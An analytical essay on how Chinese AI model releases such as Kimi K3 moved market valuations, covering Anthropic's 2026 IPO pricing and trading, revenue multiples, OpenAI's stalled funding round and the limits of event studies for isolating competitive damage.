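The most famous reaction of this kind came on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, a record for one day. Investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips if DeepSeek could train a competitive model so cheaply.

Nvidia recovered its losses from the scare within months, as spending on AI chips kept rising. In March 2025, weeks after R1 appeared, Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $61.5 billion. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Notable Capital invested in that round, when Anthropic still trailed OpenAI and the price looked high. By May 2026 Anthropic's valuation was almost 16 times as high.

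Kimi K3 caused a smaller fall in Nvidia's shares. Gordon recorded these changes on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced the model. The American figures are from the early afternoon in New York.

| Company or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | almost −30% |
| SoftBank | −9.0% |
| TSMC, the chipmaker | −7% |
| Meta | more than −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −1.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.0% |

Even if Nvidia was worth $5 trillion at the time, its 1.2 per cent fall was only $60 billion, about a tenth of its loss in January 2025. Chip shares were also falling before K3 appeared. TSMC's shares fell 7 per cent despite a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit, and some of that fall probably had nothing to do with Moonshot.

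Shares in Z.ai, another Chinese lab, fell the most. Its customers can switch to K3 more easily than Anthropic's can, because many already use its open-weight models through hosts that also sell K3. Investors may therefore have seen K3 mainly as a threat to other cheap models.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in July. Gordon notes that investors often treat SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, as a stand-in for it. But SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, so the fall in chip shares may explain part of the 9 per cent drop in SoftBank's shares.

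American technology shares recovered from the July fall. The Nasdaq 100 peaked in early October, then lost 13 per cent by mid-November, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the main American indexes reached a seven-month low, which put them below their level after K3's release. Investors were worried about high valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, and Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job in a scandal.

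### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. By the Sunday before the sale, investors had ordered nearly seven times that many, Dina reports. Anthropic raised the number to 980 million and the price to $83, for a total of about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. It also sold $26 billion of shares to strategic partners at the same price.

At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares employees and others may receive through stock options and similar awards. AsiaOne puts the value at about $1.1 trillion, counting only existing shares. The fully diluted figure is a better comparison with May's $965 billion valuation, because private valuations normally include such awards too.

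The table gives the share price and fully diluted value over the first two weeks. The 19 November prices come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the 24 November prices come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The last row follows from Forlini's report that the shares were 45 per cent above their offer price.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
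|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.49tn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75tn |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | $1.36tn |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.47tn |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $2.2tn |

Someone who bought at the first trade was down 27 per cent by the close on 24 November but up 8 per cent on 4 December. The investor Ken Fisher had told Newsweek that buyers often get a better price some time after an IPO, and in this case they could do so after three trading days.

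The fall in Anthropic's shares on 24 November had no obvious cause, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Traders bought and sold almost 500,000 options contracts by noon, some betting on further losses and others on a rebound. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", the process by which trading settles on a price, while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. Over the next seven trading days, the company's value rose by about $700 billion.

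### The hopes of $2 trillion

Expectations for Anthropic's value had risen before they fell. In June, before K3, the forecasting company FutureSearch made a middle estimate of $1.10 trillion for Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, with a low case of $750 billion and a high case of $1.7 trillion, according to BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*. Over the summer, investors came to expect $2 trillion, the Financial Times reported. In early September, odds on the betting market Polymarket implied about a 60 per cent chance of a first-day value of at least that much, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

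These expectations rose while GLM-5.2 and K3 were spreading among American developers. If investors thought the Chinese releases had damaged Anthropic, good news about its sales must have outweighed the damage.

The first-day close of $1.75 trillion was an eighth below $2 trillion. The Nasdaq 100 fell 13 per cent between early October and mid-November, and a fall of that size would have taken $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion. The general slump in technology shares is therefore large enough to explain the whole shortfall. By 4 December, Anthropic was worth more than investors had hoped for in the summer.

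### Higher sales and a lower multiple

Anthropic's valuation rose 54 per cent between May and the IPO. The revenue formula splits that increase into growth in sales and a change in the multiple.

| | May 2026 | IPO, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $47bn | $81bn | +72% |
| Revenue multiple | 20.5 | 18.4 | −10% |
| Valuation | $965bn | $1.49tn | +54% |

The $81 billion is Anthropic's own figure for the end of October. Sacra estimated $80 billion for the same date, which would give almost the same result, with sales growth of 70 per cent and a multiple of 18.6.

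Part of the increase is new money. Existing shareholders sold some of the 980 million shares in the IPO, so Anthropic received about $79 billion from it, plus $26 billion from the strategic partners. Without that $105 billion, the company was worth about $1.39 trillion, or 17.1 times its revenue. The multiple for the May round, without the $65 billion raised then, was 19.1. The multiple therefore fell by 11 per cent when new money is excluded, rather than 10 per cent when it is included.

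A multiple normally falls as a company grows into its valuation, so a falling multiple doesn't necessarily mean that investors have become less confident. If investors in November had expected the same 2030 profits as investors did in May, Anthropic's valuation would have risen by only about 5 per cent, because those profits were half a year closer. With revenue at $81 billion, that valuation would have been about 12.5 times revenue. The buyers in November paid 18.4 times revenue, so they must have expected much more from Anthropic than investors had in May, or accepted a lower return.

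By PitchBook's method, a valuation of $1.49 trillion in November required about $190 billion in free cash flow in 2030 and roughly $545 billion to $640 billion in revenue, seven to eight times October's annualised revenue. In May, buyers had counted on similar growth from a much smaller base and over a longer period.

The multiple then rose. At $2.2 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 27 times its annualised October revenue. That revenue would have had to exceed $105 billion by early December to bring the multiple back down to its May level.

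### OpenAI's funding round

In early December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even though it had already lowered its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise, according to a Financial Times report cited by Forlini. The new target valuation wasn't public.

Investors had doubts about OpenAI before K3 came out. In early June, two weeks before the release of GLM-5.2, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's finances were reportedly weaker than Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's shares were less in demand on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares of private companies.

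OpenAI had the higher multiple in June, when PitchBook put it at 26 to 34 times annualised revenue. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, so even March's $852 billion valuation would have been only 17 times revenue, well below Anthropic's multiple. Counting OpenAI's sales through cloud companies the way Anthropic counts its own would lower the multiple further.

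A delay to the $20 billion round doesn't immediately threaten OpenAI, which has large cash reserves. At the rate it expected to use up cash in 2026, $20 billion would last a little over five months. But at a low valuation, OpenAI would have to give up more of the company to raise the much larger sums it needs for its computing commitments.

OpenAI filed its draft S-1 a week after Anthropic but put off its listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The demand for Anthropic's shares supports his claim, but two weeks later OpenAI was having trouble finding buyers.

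When news of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 per cent. Anthropic's shares barely moved. Investors seem to have worried more about OpenAI's ability to pay for chips than about AI labs in general losing sales. Nvidia's former chief executive had testified in the Senate the day before, so the fall in Nvidia's shares had at least two possible causes.

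### Why share prices can't isolate Chinese competition

The damage that Chinese models did to a valuation is:

Damage = value without Chinese competition − actual value

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth without Chinese models. If its annualised revenue at the IPO would have been $90 billion and investors would have paid 22 times that, or $1.98 trillion, Chinese competition cost its shareholders almost $500 billion. If its revenue would have been $82 billion and the multiple still 18.4, the loss was only about $20 billion. In both cases Anthropic sells its shares at $83 and its valuation rises by 54 per cent from May, so the increase doesn't prove that Chinese competition was harmless.

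Economists sometimes avoid this problem with an event study, which compares a share's movement after a piece of news with the movement they would expect from the rest of the market. For K3, they would have had to use private share prices, which were too imprecise. BitMEX's article says that prices on Forge Global, a market for private shares, implied a valuation for Anthropic of between $380 billion and $965 billion, depending on the funding round used for comparison.

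An event study also measures only the effect of what investors didn't expect. Dario Amodei had expected a Chinese model to come close to the best American ones about six months later than K3 did, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Investors who agreed with them had already allowed for such a model in the price they would pay. The market's reaction to K3 would then reflect only its early arrival, which might be a small part of the total effect of Chinese competition.

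Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese competition either. Both compete with the same Chinese models, yet investors paid more for Anthropic and resisted paying for OpenAI, so something else must explain much of the difference. Chinese competition could still have lowered both valuations, and it may have hurt OpenAI more, since OpenAI cut its prices earlier and further.

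Many other things affected Anthropic's price in November. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, mentions fears of an AI bubble, possible regulation by the next Congress, public hostility to AI and the higher cost of borrowing. The required return is especially important, since raising it from 12 to 14 per cent, with no change in sales or competition, lowers the value by 23 per cent in the example above. Anthropic also warned buyers that it would balance profits against "the public good", which some investors may see as another risk.

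Anthropic's offering included only about 5.5 per cent of its shares, on a fully diluted basis. Trading in those shares sets the value of the whole company, so a few large buyers or sellers can move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day. An event study of how Chinese models affect the valuation would need a release that surprised investors on a day with little other news, and by 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days.
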